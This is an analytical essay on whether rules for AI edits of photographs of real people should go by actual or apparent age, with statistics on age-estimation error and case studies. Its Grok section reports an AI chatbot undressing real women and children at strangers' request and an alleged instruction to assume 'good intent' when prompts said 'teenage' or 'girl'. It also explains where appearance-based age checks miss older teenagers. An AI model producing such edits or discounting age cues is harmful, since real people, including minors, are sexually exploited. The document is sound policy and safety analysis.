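# Actual age and apparent age in rules for AI edits of photographs of real people

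## What an age rule has to decide when a photograph is edited

An AI image editor is a program that alters a picture according to written instructions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released one in March 2025 as part of its GPT-4o model, which can take images as inputs and transform them (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). People use such programs to change a background or repair an old family print. Some people also use them to make friends, relatives and strangers, including children, appear undressed. Companies and lawmakers therefore write rules based on age, and each rule has to specify whose age counts and how to determine it.

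Suppose a 17-year-old who looks 22 posts a photograph of herself in a winter coat, and someone who knows her uploads it to an AI editor and asks for a sexualized version. A rule against sexual images of people who look under 18 would allow the edit, because she looks like an adult in both the photograph and the result. The edit would be forbidden if the rule covered sexual images made from photographs of people who are actually under 18, but the editor has no obvious way of knowing her age.

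The photograph she posted is the *source image*. Her *actual age* is 17. Her *apparent age* is 22, which is the age a viewer or a classifier (image-sorting software) assigns her from appearance alone. A *sexualized edit* adds nudity, sexual conduct, or sexually suggestive clothing or posing to a person's image. When the person is a child, the result may be *CSAM* (child sexual abuse material), which some statutes call "child pornography".

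An *identity-anchored test* depends on how old the real person in the source image is or was. Despite the test's name, nobody has to establish who the person is, only their age. An *appearance-anchored test* depends on how old the person in an image looks, whoever they are. If the photographed person's birth certificate came to light after the edit, it would matter only under the identity-anchored test, where it would settle the question.

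A *miss* is a case that the rule should have stopped but allowed, and a *false alarm* is a case that it should have allowed but stopped. Some rules accept more false alarms to reduce misses by using an *age buffer*, which treats people who look 18 or older, but younger than a set age, as possible minors. A buffer that runs to 25 would cover the girl at the bus stop, but also many people who really are 22.

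### The person in the picture and the person at the keyboard

Public argument about age online is mostly about whether a site should check that visitors are old enough to enter. A rule for editing photographs must instead address the age of the person shown. *Age Determination*, a May 2024 guide from the outsourcing company Teleperformance (TP) and three partner organizations, distinguishes age verification from age determination. Age verification typically establishes a user's age when a platform decides whether to let that person open an account. Age determination means judging whether an existing piece of content shows a child, based mainly on how the person looks.

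Even if an editor verifies beyond doubt that its user is 40, that gives no information about the girl in the winter coat. An age check at upload can cover the person in the picture only where that person is the user or takes part in the upload. Aylo, a company that worked on the guide, requires identity checks for all uploaders and performers, TP reports. That works for people who appear on a platform by arrangement, but the girl made no arrangement with anyone.

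### Where an editor can check a request

Large developers check a request at several points, and the evidence about age differs at each. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, of September 2026, describes a policy check on the request before it reaches the image model, a check on the uploaded picture, a combined analysis of picture and text, and a check on the finished image before the user sees it. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes filters on the text, on images uploaded for editing, and on the output.

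In the text of a request, a user may state an age or a fact that implies one, such as a school year. A remark that the girl is in eleventh grade is good evidence that she is a minor, since the user gains nothing by inventing it, but a statement that she is an adult is very little evidence that she is one. Many requests contain no hint of age.

The source image shows how the person looked on one day, and sometimes where they were. TP gives the example of a child-sized bicycle, which a reviewer may count as evidence that the person beside it is a child. Clothes and makeup can instead suggest an older age. The guide describes a trend of "aging up", in which young children, particularly girls, come to look older than they are.

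A check on the source image usually relies on how old the person looks, so it isn't an identity-anchored test, even though it examines a photograph of the real person. The classifier described in OpenAI's 2025 addendum sorts uploads by whether they show no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. It is meant to keep real minors out of the editor, but it judges by appearance, so a 17-year-old who looks 22 is likely to be classified as an adult. Evidence of her actual age would have to come from something other than her looks, such as a dated caption or a school badge.

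Checking the text and image together can reveal problems that neither shows alone. A photograph of someone at a bus stop is harmless, and so are many clothing requests with no photograph attached, but together they can amount to a sexualized edit of a particular person. The combined check also connects a remark about age to a face. It can reveal a request for a *childlike edit*, which makes an adult look like a child by changing face, body, clothing or setting, before the edited picture is made.

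An output filter can estimate the person's apparent age in the edited picture, but the edit may have made them look older or younger. If the filter receives only that picture, it cannot use evidence of actual age that the edit removed, such as a school badge. An identity-anchored rule, which depends on the person's actual age, therefore requires the output check to have access to the source image, or at least to what the earlier checks found in it.

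### People who do not exist

A wholly synthetic person, invented by a model from a text description, has an apparent age but no date of birth, so age rules for such images can only be based on appearance. For example, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* documentation lists a setting that allows images of adults but not of children. For invented people, "adults" can only mean people who look like adults.

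The same wording seems to fit edited photographs, so a rule-writer may not notice what has changed. The source now shows a real person, whose date of birth can contradict her looks and who bears the consequences of the edit. According to its addendum, OpenAI in March 2025 permitted photorealistic images of invented children, subject to its safety rules, but at launch barred edits of uploaded images of photorealistic children. Two pictures could show equally young faces and be treated differently because one of them began as an upload.

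A real person can also appear in an image without an upload, when a user names someone famous whose face the model has learned. Google Cloud lists separate filter categories for children, based on age, and for celebrities, based on likeness to a known individual. The broader term *recognizable person* covers anyone whom others could recognize as an actual individual by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. It includes the girl at the bus stop, whom everyone at her school would recognize but no celebrity filter would detect.

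### Three ages

"Actual age" can mean the person's age at the time of the photograph or at the time of the edit. The edited image also has its own apparent age.

Recent lawsuits allege that AI was used to sexualize childhood photographs of women who are now adults. A complaint against SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, until recently called xAI, alleges that the stepfather of a woman in her 20s used the company's chatbot, Grok, to produce about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from a single photograph of her at about 11, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Ashley St. Clair, a 27-year-old commentator, alleges that users found photographs of her at 14, fully clothed, and that Grok undressed her at their request, as Delouya (2026) reports in *Ashley St. Clair. mother of Elon Musk's son, sues his AI bot*.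 Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Whether "underage" covers an edit of St. Clair's photograph from when she was 14 depends on whether the word refers to her age when the photograph was taken or when it was edited.

Anyone who is under 18 when a photograph is edited was also under 18 when it was taken. A rule based on the date of the photograph therefore covers everything that a rule based on the date of the edit covers, as well as childhood photographs of people who are now adults. A rule based on the date of the edit leaves both of these women outside the identity-anchored test. An appearance-anchored test might still have protected them, provided the results looked like the girls in the photographs.

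The apparent age of the output is less definite than either date. Researchers measure it by asking many people to guess. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020) uses almost 8,000 images, each with guesses from an average of 38 people, and takes the mean guess as the apparent age. *Apparent Age Estimation Using Ensemble of Deep Learning Models* (2016) warns that such labels vary with the conditions of the picture and the person guessing. Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues (2019), in *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression*, treat makeup, facial expression, gender and race as influences on the guess, and also test a model that varies its estimate with the observer's gender. A rule about people who "look under 18" therefore has to specify whether that judgment comes from a classifier, a moderator or the average of a crowd. This matters most close to 18, where both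 software and human reviewers are poor at telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

### The four combinations

The person in the photograph may be a minor or an adult, and the person in the edited image may look like either, which gives four combinations. A person counts here as a minor if she was under 18 when the photograph was taken. The comparison assumes that the actual-age and appearance-anchored tests both work without error, and that the appearance-anchored test is applied to the output with no age buffer.

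| | Output looks like a minor | Output looks like an adult |
|---|---|---|
| **Person is a minor** | Both tests stop the sexualized edit. | The identity-anchored test stops the sexualized edit, and the appearance-anchored test lets it through. |
| **Person is an adult** | The identity-anchored test lets the sexualized edit through, and the appearance-anchored test stops it. | Neither test stops the sexualized edit. |

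The girl at the bus stop belongs in the upper right cell. The lower left holds childlike edits of adults and photographs of adults who look young. In both cells, actual and apparent age disagree, and better technology does not change that. A system that estimated apparent age perfectly would correctly put the girl's at 22 and still allow the edit. Imperfect systems also make estimation errors.

Most sexualized edits of adults fall in the lower right cell, and an age rule does not protect the people in them. A rule about consent, or about real people in general, might. Delouya reports that after the public outcry over Grok in January 2026, xAI said the chatbot would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing" on the social network X. Such a rule depends on whether the person is real, regardless of age, so if it worked perfectly it would protect the people in both rows of the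 table. Age would still matter where an editor allows some sexualized edits of consenting adults, such as for a swimwear catalogue, and in deciding what happens after a refusal, such as a report to the authorities.

Statistics on the problem count children either by apparent age, the left-hand column of the table, or by actual age, the upper row. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used apparent age when it estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which 23,000 "appeared to depict children", according to Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex, is taking …*. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), a statement from the United Nations agency for children, uses actual age. It estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually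 explicit deepfakes in the past year, based on modelling from household surveys of internet users aged 12 to 17. A 17-year-old who looks 22 could be included in UNICEF's figure but would probably be missing from the Center's. The two figures also differ in unit, place and period, so neither can be used to check the other.

### The case for going by actual age

The main premise for an identity-anchored test comes from UNICEF, which says that a child whose image or identity is used in this way is "directly victimised". The girl at the bus stop is harmed when classmates recognize her, and they already know how old she is. A stranger's guess at her age doesn't affect that harm. This argument becomes stronger as image-editing tools improve. OpenAI says that its latest image model retains more of a picture's details through an edit, and that without safeguards its greater realism could allow more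 convincing deepfakes of real people.

Actual age is also more stable than apparent age, because an edit can change how old someone looks but not when she was born. If a rule tests only the output, the person who asks for the edit has some control over the fact on which the rule depends. A test of appearance also protects minors unequally, since a 17-year-old who looks her age gets more protection than one who looks older. The difference can follow ethnicity, because, as TP notes, people of some races or cultures may look older or younger to moderators from other groups.

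An obvious objection to the identity-anchored test is that the editor receives only a picture and a sentence, and in the case of the girl at the bus stop neither reveals her age. If the test can operate only when a caption or a badge shows the person's age, it may stop few of the edits in the upper right cell. Its defenders can answer that the rule would still apply after the edit is made. If the girl or her mother reported the picture, the company would have to remove it and act against the account, even if no classifier could have reliably blocked the edit in advance. Under a pure appearance test, the company could agree that she is 17 and still find that nobody had broken the age rule. This seems to me a strong argument for using the identity-anchored test to handle complaints, but it does little to show that the test would prevent such edits.

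The other objection, shown in the lower left cell, is that an identity-anchored test on its own permits a sexualized edit that makes an adult look like a child. The UNICEF statement does not support relying on that test alone. It classes AI-generated sexualized images of children as CSAM even where no victim is identifiable, on the ground that they normalise exploitation and fuel demand. Under this argument, a child's actual age is a sufficient reason to refuse a sexualized edit, and a childlike appearance remains another.

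## Estimating age from appearance and how large the errors are

An appearance check estimates a person's age from a picture of their face, or just classifies them as a child or an adult. Software makes most of these checks, and human reviewers handle the doubtful cases. The software is commonly off by a year or two, which matters most for people close to 18.

### How software estimates an age

A facial age estimator first finds the face in the picture and converts it into a list of numbers that represents its features. A model trained on faces of known age turns those numbers into an estimate, which the system then compares with a cut-off, such as 18. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, distinguishes age estimation from facial recognition, which compares a face with a database to find out who someone is.

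Developers can train the model to estimate age as a single figure, such as 17.4 years (regression), or to sort faces into age ranges (classification). OpenAI's classifier for uploads uses classification to separate children from adults. If the model gives an age in years, a rule-writer can raise the cut-off from 18 to 21 or 25. If it classifies people only as children or adults, she can require more confidence before the editor treats someone as an adult, but she would have to test which ages the stricter setting catches because the confidence score is not in years.

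Classifiers built for one age threshold did no better at that threshold than general age estimators when Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*.

NIST measures error against the person's actual age. If its test set included the girl at the bus stop and the software estimated her age as 22, NIST would record an error of five years, even though most strangers would guess the same age. The published figures therefore combine the software's mistakes in reading faces with errors that better software can't reduce, which occur because some people look older or younger than they are.

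### How people judge age

TP wrote its guide to age determination with the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC), the child-safety technology group Thorn, and Aylo, which runs pornography sites. The guide recommends screening the material with software and then having people check the results. Reviewers compare the person in the picture with written descriptions of physical development at different ages, often using the Tanner scale, which divides puberty into stages. Children reach each stage at different ages, and many 17-year-olds have reached the last one, so the scale is more useful for a 12-year-old than for the girl at the bus stop.

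Reviewers also look for clues in the setting. Information about the account that posted the picture could help them, but TP notes that moderators working through a queue typically don't see it. Reviewers who remain unsure usually treat the person as a child. TP warns that the resulting false alarms are costly and can harm users.

The guide gives no error rate for reviewers, and the quality check it recommends might not produce one. In that check, a manager compiles a "golden set" of images, each with the answer the manager considers correct, and compares the reviewers' decisions with those answers. Unless the answers are based on documents that show the person's age, the comparison shows only whether reviewers agree with the manager, and both could be wrong.

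Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022, quoted in TP) compared human observers with age-estimation software. The software was less accurate and more biased, but its errors followed a similar pattern. Both overestimated the age of smiling faces, the software more so. Both were also less accurate for smiling faces than for neutral ones, and for female faces than for male ones, and these drops in accuracy were larger for the software.

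These results weaken the case for human review as an independent check. If a smile raises the software's estimate of a girl's age, it probably makes her look older to the reviewer too, who may then confirm the mistake. A reviewer adds more by noticing a caption with a date or a school badge, which an estimator that receives only the face cannot use.

British asylum cases give some evidence of how often people misjudge age. Officials have to decide whether a young person who arrived alone is a child or an adult. POST reports that of those whom officials initially judged to be adults between July and December 2025, 17% were later assessed as children. Reviewers of photographs may make more errors, because they cannot question the person as officials can. But age is often in doubt in this group, so the figure would be too high for a random set of faces. The later assessments may also be mistaken.

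### The size of the errors

Most independent figures for software come from NIST, which runs companies' algorithms on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Its basic measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average number of years by which estimates differ from actual age in either direction.

Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports in *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* that the lowest mean error for ages 13 to 17 in NIST's November 2026 results is 1.45 years, achieved by an Innovatrics algorithm. An Idemia algorithm follows at 1.47 years. Both figures come from visa photographs taken in Mexico, so they cover only one population and one kind of photograph.

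Errors are larger just above 18. In the August 2025 tables by Hanaoka and colleagues, the lowest mean error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 1.9 years on arrest photographs to 2.6 years on visa photographs. The worst algorithm was out by 10.5 years on the visa photographs, so a rule that requires only "age estimation" guarantees very little accuracy. POST cites Home Office guidance that puts the best systems' mean error at about 2.5 years around the boundary between 16 and 18, well above 1.45 years.

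Developers themselves report even lower errors. Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, reported mean errors of 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17 and 2.1 years for ages 18 to 24 in July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*. In NIST's August 2025 tables, the newest Yoti model's mean error for ages 18 to 24 was higher, at 2.4 years on arrest photographs and between 3.1 and 4.3 years on the other three sets.

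Differences between the photographs may explain much of the gap. Yoti trains its models mainly on close-cropped selfies and says that results from different tests are comparable only if the image conditions are similar. An outside test partly supports the company. Biometric Update's *New ACCS evaluation of Yoti age estimation* reports that the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, measured a mean error of 1.05 years for 18-year-olds with Yoti's September 2024 model.

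NIST's results also vary with image quality. Its border photographs, which NIST describes as frequently off-angle and poorly lit, generally produce larger errors than portraits taken in immigration offices. An image editor receives party snapshots, cropped group pictures and scans of old prints. Error rates measured on selfies taken for an age check are probably too low for these images, and error rates measured on official portraits may be too.

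### Too old or too young

The mean absolute error treats an estimate three years too high the same as one three years too low. The direction of the error matters for an editor, because overestimating a minor's age can cause a miss, while underestimating an adult's can cause a false alarm. NIST's terms can mislead here, because its tests concern age limits for buyers and website visitors, and it therefore calls a minor whom the software accepts as old enough a "false positive".

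Software tends to overestimate the ages of younger people and underestimate those of older people, according to Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*, an analysis of earlier 2026 results from NIST. Two of the most accurate algorithms, from ROC and Yoti, markedly overestimated teenagers' ages. Overestimation is the more dangerous error for a rule that protects minors. Innovatrics' newest algorithm underestimates by about 0.3 years on average across ages 14 to 52, but it could still overestimate the ages of 17-year-olds.

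The errors also differ by sex and origin. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reports mean errors for people aged 14 to 30 that range from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 for women born in East Africa, with larger errors for women than for men. Outcomes can differ much more than these averages do. In the August 2025 tables, an Innovatrics algorithm put 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa at 25 or older, against 2% of boys from the same region and 1.4% of girls born in East Asia. Most algorithms recognize 17-year-old boys as minors more reliably than girls of that age, but exceptions include one from Neurotechnology, which put 76% of the East African boys and 39% of the girls at 25 or older.

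NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity and does not measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues explain that recovering skin tone from photographs is unreliable, and that an algorithm may respond to many other features of a face, such as the jaw or the cheekbones. Yoti (2025) reports results by skin tone. For girls aged 6 to 12, its mean error is 1.1 years for the lightest of three skin-tone groups and 1.5 years for the darkest. For boys, the figures are 1.1 and 1.3 years.

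Yoti argues that suitable thresholds make the rates of correct decisions very similar across groups. This can work in principle, because a cut-off far enough above 18 will catch nearly all minors even if the software is less accurate for some of them. According to NIST's figures for 17-year-olds, however, a cut-off of 25 is not always high enough.

The same bias affects who passes an age cut-off. Biometric Update reports that at a cut-off of 25, algorithms on average accepted about 70% of 24-year-old men born in East Africa as old enough, but only 51% of 24-year-old women born in Eastern Europe. An AI photo editor with that cut-off would wrongly treat more of the Eastern European women as possible minors, and it would give less protection to East African teenagers, whose ages the leading algorithms tend to overestimate.

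### What these errors mean near 18

A simple calculation shows how a mean error of between one and three years affects decisions near the limit. Suppose that the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on the actual age. Their standard deviation, σ, is then the mean absolute error multiplied by √(π/2), or about 1.25. For someone of actual age *a*, whose makeup or pose adds *b* years to the estimate, the chance that the estimate reaches a cut-off *c* is

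1 − Φ((*c* − *a* − *b*) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With NIST's best figure of 1.45 years for teenagers, σ is about 1.82. A person aged exactly 17 is one year below a cut-off of 18, which is 0.55 standard deviations, so the estimate reaches 18 about 29% of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for Yoti's own figure of 1.1 years and for the 2.5 years in the Home Office guidance. Each column uses the same mean error for every age, although the real errors grow above 18.

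| Actual age and result | Mean error 1.1 years | Mean error 1.45 years | Mean error 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 16, estimate is 18 or over | 7% | 14% | 26% |
| Exactly 17, estimate is 18 or over | 23% | 29% | 37% |
| Exactly 16, makeup or pose adds 1.5 years, estimate is 18 or over | 36% | 39% | 44% |
| Exactly 17, estimate is 21 or over | 0.2% | 1.4% | 10% |
| Exactly 20, estimate is under 21 | 77% | 71% | 63% |
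| Exactly 22, estimate is under 25 | 99% | 95% | 83% |

The first three rows are misses under a rule with no age buffer. The same mean error has very little effect further from the limit. With a mean error of 1.45 years, the software would give an adult age to about one 12-year-old in 2,000. Close to 18, better accuracy reduces misses only modestly. TP quotes an older Yoti mean error of 1.4 years for ages 13 to 17, which gives a 28% chance of a miss at exactly 17. Yoti's later figure of 1.1 years gives 23%.

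Even these figures are favourable to the software, because "exactly 17" means on the seventeenth birthday, while people who are 17 are on average halfway to 18. If their birthdays are spread evenly through the year, the middle column's 29% becomes about 39%. The 1.5 years added for makeup or pose is only an illustration, since NIST does not test the effect of cosmetics.

The last three rows show the effect of an age buffer. In the middle column, moving the cut-off to 21 reduces misses at exactly 17 from 29% to 1.4%, but also stops 71% of 20-year-olds. More accurate software would not reduce these false alarms, because a perfect estimator would place every 20-year-old below 21 and the rule would stop all of them. The false alarms result from the rule-writer's choice of cut-off and fall mainly on people in their early twenties.

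The girl at the bus stop looks five years older than she is, so *b* is 5. With a σ of 1.82, the software would accept her as an adult about 99% of the time at a cut-off of 18, 71% at 21, and 5% at 25. A buffer that works well for typical 17-year-olds can therefore give her little protection unless it is extended by several years.

### How well buffers work in tests

Buffers are less safe than they would be if the errors followed a normal curve. With such a curve and a mean error of 1.45 years, the software would estimate fewer than one 17-year-old in 10,000 to be 25 or older. In the August 2025 tables by Hanaoka and colleagues, the four best algorithms each estimated between 1.9% and 2.7% of 17-year-olds in immigration-office photographs to be 25 or older.

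The 1.45-year figure comes from newer software and different photographs, which explains part of the discrepancy but not all of it. Regula's algorithm had a mean error of 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24 on the immigration-office photographs. If its errors followed a normal curve with that mean error, it would put about 0.3% of 17-year-olds at 25 or above, but the measured rate was 2.4%. Differences between groups probably contribute to this gap, since the rate was 7% for girls born in East Africa and close to zero for boys born in Eastern Europe. A rule-writer therefore cannot work out from the mean error how many 17-year-olds a buffer will miss, and needs a count of those misses.

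Measured this way, buffers still help a great deal. NIST found in 2014 that with the best algorithm of the time, a 17-year-old had a 29% chance of passing for 21. In its November 2026 results on border photographs, the best algorithm accepted only 0.2% of underage men and 0.3% of underage women at a cut-off of 25, according to Biometric Update. But only one of the 61 algorithms, from Idemia, kept this rate below 1% for both sexes on every type of photograph, at cut-offs of 25 for a legal age of 18 and 28 for a legal age of 21.

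Error rates for minors aged 14 to 17 as a group also look better than those for 17-year-olds alone, because 14-year-olds are easier to recognize as minors. With a cut-off of 25, an earlier Idemia algorithm accepted 0.2% of boys and 0.9% of girls aged 14 to 17, but 1.9% of 17-year-olds.

Yoti's own tests again found a lower error rate than NIST's. On the company's selfies, the software accepted 1.10% of 14- to 17-year-olds with a cut-off of 21 and 0.04% with a cut-off of 25. On NIST's immigration-office photographs, an earlier Yoti model with a cut-off of 25 accepted 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls in that age group. A buffer's measured performance can therefore depend heavily on the test, but these two tests used different models and different photographs, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

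Hanaoka and colleagues also measured how often adults trigger false alarms. For one Innovatrics algorithm, raising the cut-off from 22 to 25 reduced misses from 6.6% to 1.1%, and raising it to 28 reduced them to 0.1%, but false alarms rose from 5% to 12% and then to 20%. The miss rates cover ages 13 to 17 and give older minors more weight, while the false-alarm rates weight every age from 18 to 71 equally. An editor whose users mostly upload pictures of people in their twenties will have a much higher false-alarm rate.

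Shops and websites that use these cut-offs can also ask for proof of age. Under the "Challenge 25" policy common in British shops, someone who looks under 25 has to show identification, so a 22-year-old can still buy alcohol. An image editor usually can't ask the person in the photograph, so it normally refuses to edit photographs of adults who look too young unless it has other evidence of their age.

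### Estimating age after an edit

NIST's figures come from official photographs of people as they sat or stood before a camera. They do not show how accurate an estimator is on a face that an image model has redrawn. Since an edit can also change how old someone looks, an estimate from an edited picture reflects several things at once:

estimate = actual age + how much older or younger the person looks + effect of the source photograph + effect of the edit + the software's error

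The second and third terms can be negative, and so can the last two. An estimate of 24 for a finished picture is not enough to tell whether the person is 24 or is a 16-year-old whom the edit has made to look like an adult.

Running the estimator on the source image as well helps to isolate the effect of the edit, because the first three terms are largely the same in both pictures. An editor's operator has the original and knows what changed, which is an advantage over a moderator who finds the finished picture elsewhere. If the errors on the two pictures were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1.82 years, the difference between the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 years. Errors on the same face are probably related, which would make the comparison somewhat more precise. A gap of eight years would be good evidence that the edit changed the person's apparent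 age, but a gap of two years could easily come from estimation error.

Comparing the two estimates does not establish the person's actual age. For the girl at the bus stop, both estimates could be 22 and still be wrong. The software could correct for this only if it had data on how much older she looks than she is.

In a test reported by Hanaoka, NIST gave five algorithms an earlier photograph of each person whose age they were estimating, along with the person's age in that photograph. All five improved, and the best algorithm's mean error fell from 3.0 years to 2.0. An editor will seldom have such a photograph, and an algorithm with a mean error of two years will still estimate many 17-year-olds to be 18 or older.

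## Sexualized edits of teenagers who look adult

The girl at the bus stop passes an appearance-anchored test because she looks 22 in the original photograph. A teenager who looks her age can also pass if the test applies only to the edited picture, because a sexualized edit may give her an adult's body, heavier makeup or clothes that people associate with adults.

Suppose, for illustration, that a girl of exactly 17 looks 17 in the source image and 21 after the edit. Age-estimation software with a mean error of 1.45 years would classify her as an adult about 29% of the time in the source image and about 95% of the time in the edited one. A cut-off of 21 for the edited image would still let about half of these edits through.

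An editor that refuses when the person looks under 18 in either the source image or the edited image would stop roughly seven in ten of these edits, nearly all because of the source image. Checking both images would do almost nothing to protect the girl at the bus stop.

Software that estimates age from the face alone ignores any body the edit has added, which helps if the edit didn't change the face. A human reviewer or a general vision model looks at the whole picture, so an adult body may lead either to judge the face as adult too.

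### Edits of classmates

In September 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, reported that fake nude images of their daughters, aged 11 to 17, were circulating on WhatsApp. A juvenile court in Badajoz found that 15 minors had taken the girls' faces from social media profiles and used AI to put them on images of naked female bodies. It convicted them of 20 counts of creating child abuse images and 20 counts of offences against the victims' moral integrity. In July 2024 it sentenced them to a year's probation and ordered them to attend classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

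In November 2023, the leaders of Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, received a tip through a state safety line but did not tell the police. The head of the school and the president of its board left a year later, after parents threatened to sue. In December 2024 the district attorney charged two boys over 347 images and videos of 60 people, all but one of them under 18.

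Beverly Vista Middle School in Beverly Hills, California, had 16 victims, all eighth-graders. The school district expelled five students in March 2024, within weeks of learning about the images.

Classmates who know that a girl is in eighth grade can tell that she is probably 13 or 14 without judging her age from her face. A school can check the date of birth in its records, which is the only reliable way to separate the one adult in the Lancaster case from the 59 minors. An AI editor that receives a cropped portrait has neither the girl's grade nor her date of birth.

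These cases show what the people around a victim know, but not how often an appearance test fails. The public accounts do not give the girls' apparent ages, and many of the younger ones probably looked like children in their photographs. The editing tools used on those pictures may have had no age check.

### Grok and the photographs on X

In late December 2025 the social network X began letting users edit images on the platform, including images other people had posted, according to Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*. Users could also reply to a post and ask the Grok chatbot's account to alter the picture, and the account would publish the result.

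In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace a surge in images posted by Grok to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the user had not written the original post. Most of the sexualized images of minors that Bouchaud found by hand involved teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless change. Other users then asked for sexualized versions in the comments. The teenagers' part in the first edit gave Grok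 no reason to treat them as participants in the later ones.

X first responded by limiting image creation through Grok to paying users, on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). On 14 January it announced the rule against editing "images of real people in revealing clothing", which applies regardless of age but requires deciding which clothes are revealing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. If an AI editor allows such edits for adults, the person's age matters again.

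Accounts differ on whether the new limits applied to the standalone Grok app. Conger and colleagues reported in January that the limits did not. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, says that the company blocked images of real people in revealing attire in the app too at around that time. NBC News found Grok still undressing real people in April, according to Engadget's *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* (2026).

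The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) represents three people who say that users turned real photographs of them as minors into CSAM with Grok. Their complaint alleges that xAI's standing instructions told the model to assume "good intent" when a user wrote "teenage" or "girl". No court has ruled on that claim. If it is true, xAI told its model to discount wording that is one of the few signs of actual age an AI editor receives, and the only one that would help when a girl looks 22.

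### How researchers counted the children

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), an OpenAI model scored how likely each image was to be photorealistic, to be sexualized and to show a minor. People then reviewed the images flagged as likely to show a child to confirm that the person clearly appeared to be under 18.

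The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, or 0.5% of the total sampled. Each sampled image represents about 231 images in the full set, so the Center estimated that the full set contained 23,338 such images, as tabulated by The Decoder. Because the estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Human reviewers could remove an adult whom the model had mistaken for a child, but they would not have seen pictures of teenagers it had mistaken for adults. The requirement that a person "clearly" appear under 18 also excluded doubtful cases. This screening process makes the 101 images more credible as pictures of people who look like children, but it leaves out older teenagers.

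The Center did not examine the source photographs or the users' requests. According to the *Independent*'s report, carried by Newswav, the Center therefore could not tell which images were edits and which Grok had generated without a source photograph, whether a source photograph was already sexualized, or whether the person had consented. It could have checked actual age in a few cases, since the sample included images of four child actors, whose dates of birth are usually public.

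Bouchaud collected about 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, and used Google's Gemini model to estimate the apparent age of anyone shown. In 2% of the images, or about 400, someone appeared to be 18 or younger. These include images of people who look exactly 18 and of people in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud then reviewed these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, 0.15% of the collection.

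The Center's 0.5% and Bouchaud's 2% therefore measure different things, and their collection periods overlap by only four days. Bouchaud found the pattern of replies to teenagers by reading users' requests while examining the images of minors. But the report doesn't describe any check of the source photographs or of anyone's actual age.

Both counts would probably include the girl at the bus stop among the adults. She would look typical in Bouchaud's collection, where the median apparent age of the women was 22.5. The *New York Times* estimate of 1.8 million sexualized images of women, reported by Conger and colleagues, has the same limitation. One model identified images containing women and another identified sexual images, so a 17-year-old who looked adult would count as a woman.

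The Center's figures imply about 2.98 million sexualized images that it did not count as showing children. If 1% of those came from photographs of real people under 18, they would add nearly 30,000 images and more than double the Center's estimate for children. Nobody has measured that share, and it could be much lower or higher.

Adults may also have been mistaken for minors. Estimators often misjudge people close to 18, so some of Bouchaud's 400 images probably show young-looking adults. The Center's stricter review makes this mistake less likely, but a reviewer who sees only the edited picture cannot rule it out. Some of the "children" may also be adults whom Grok made look younger, or people who never existed.

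Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, which is more definite than the Center's method supports. The figure is the Center's central estimate, not a minimum, and the Center counts images of people in swimwear or underwear as "sexualized", though such images may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation, which classifies such material in the UK, found clearly criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web that had allegedly come from Grok. As of early January it had found nothing comparable from Grok on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026).

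### What regulators and courts have decided about Grok

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found in June 2026 that X and xAI had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualized deepfakes, and that a reasonable person would consider this use inappropriate. According to Mondaq, Canadian privacy law covers information about "an identifiable individual", and a deepfake qualifies even though what it shows is false. The finding therefore protects an adult-looking 17-year-old without anyone having to establish her age.

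The companies disputed the conclusions. Dufresne had recommended that xAI suspend its image generator until it could show that its safeguards worked. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI refused but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits, and that Dufresne has no power to compel it.

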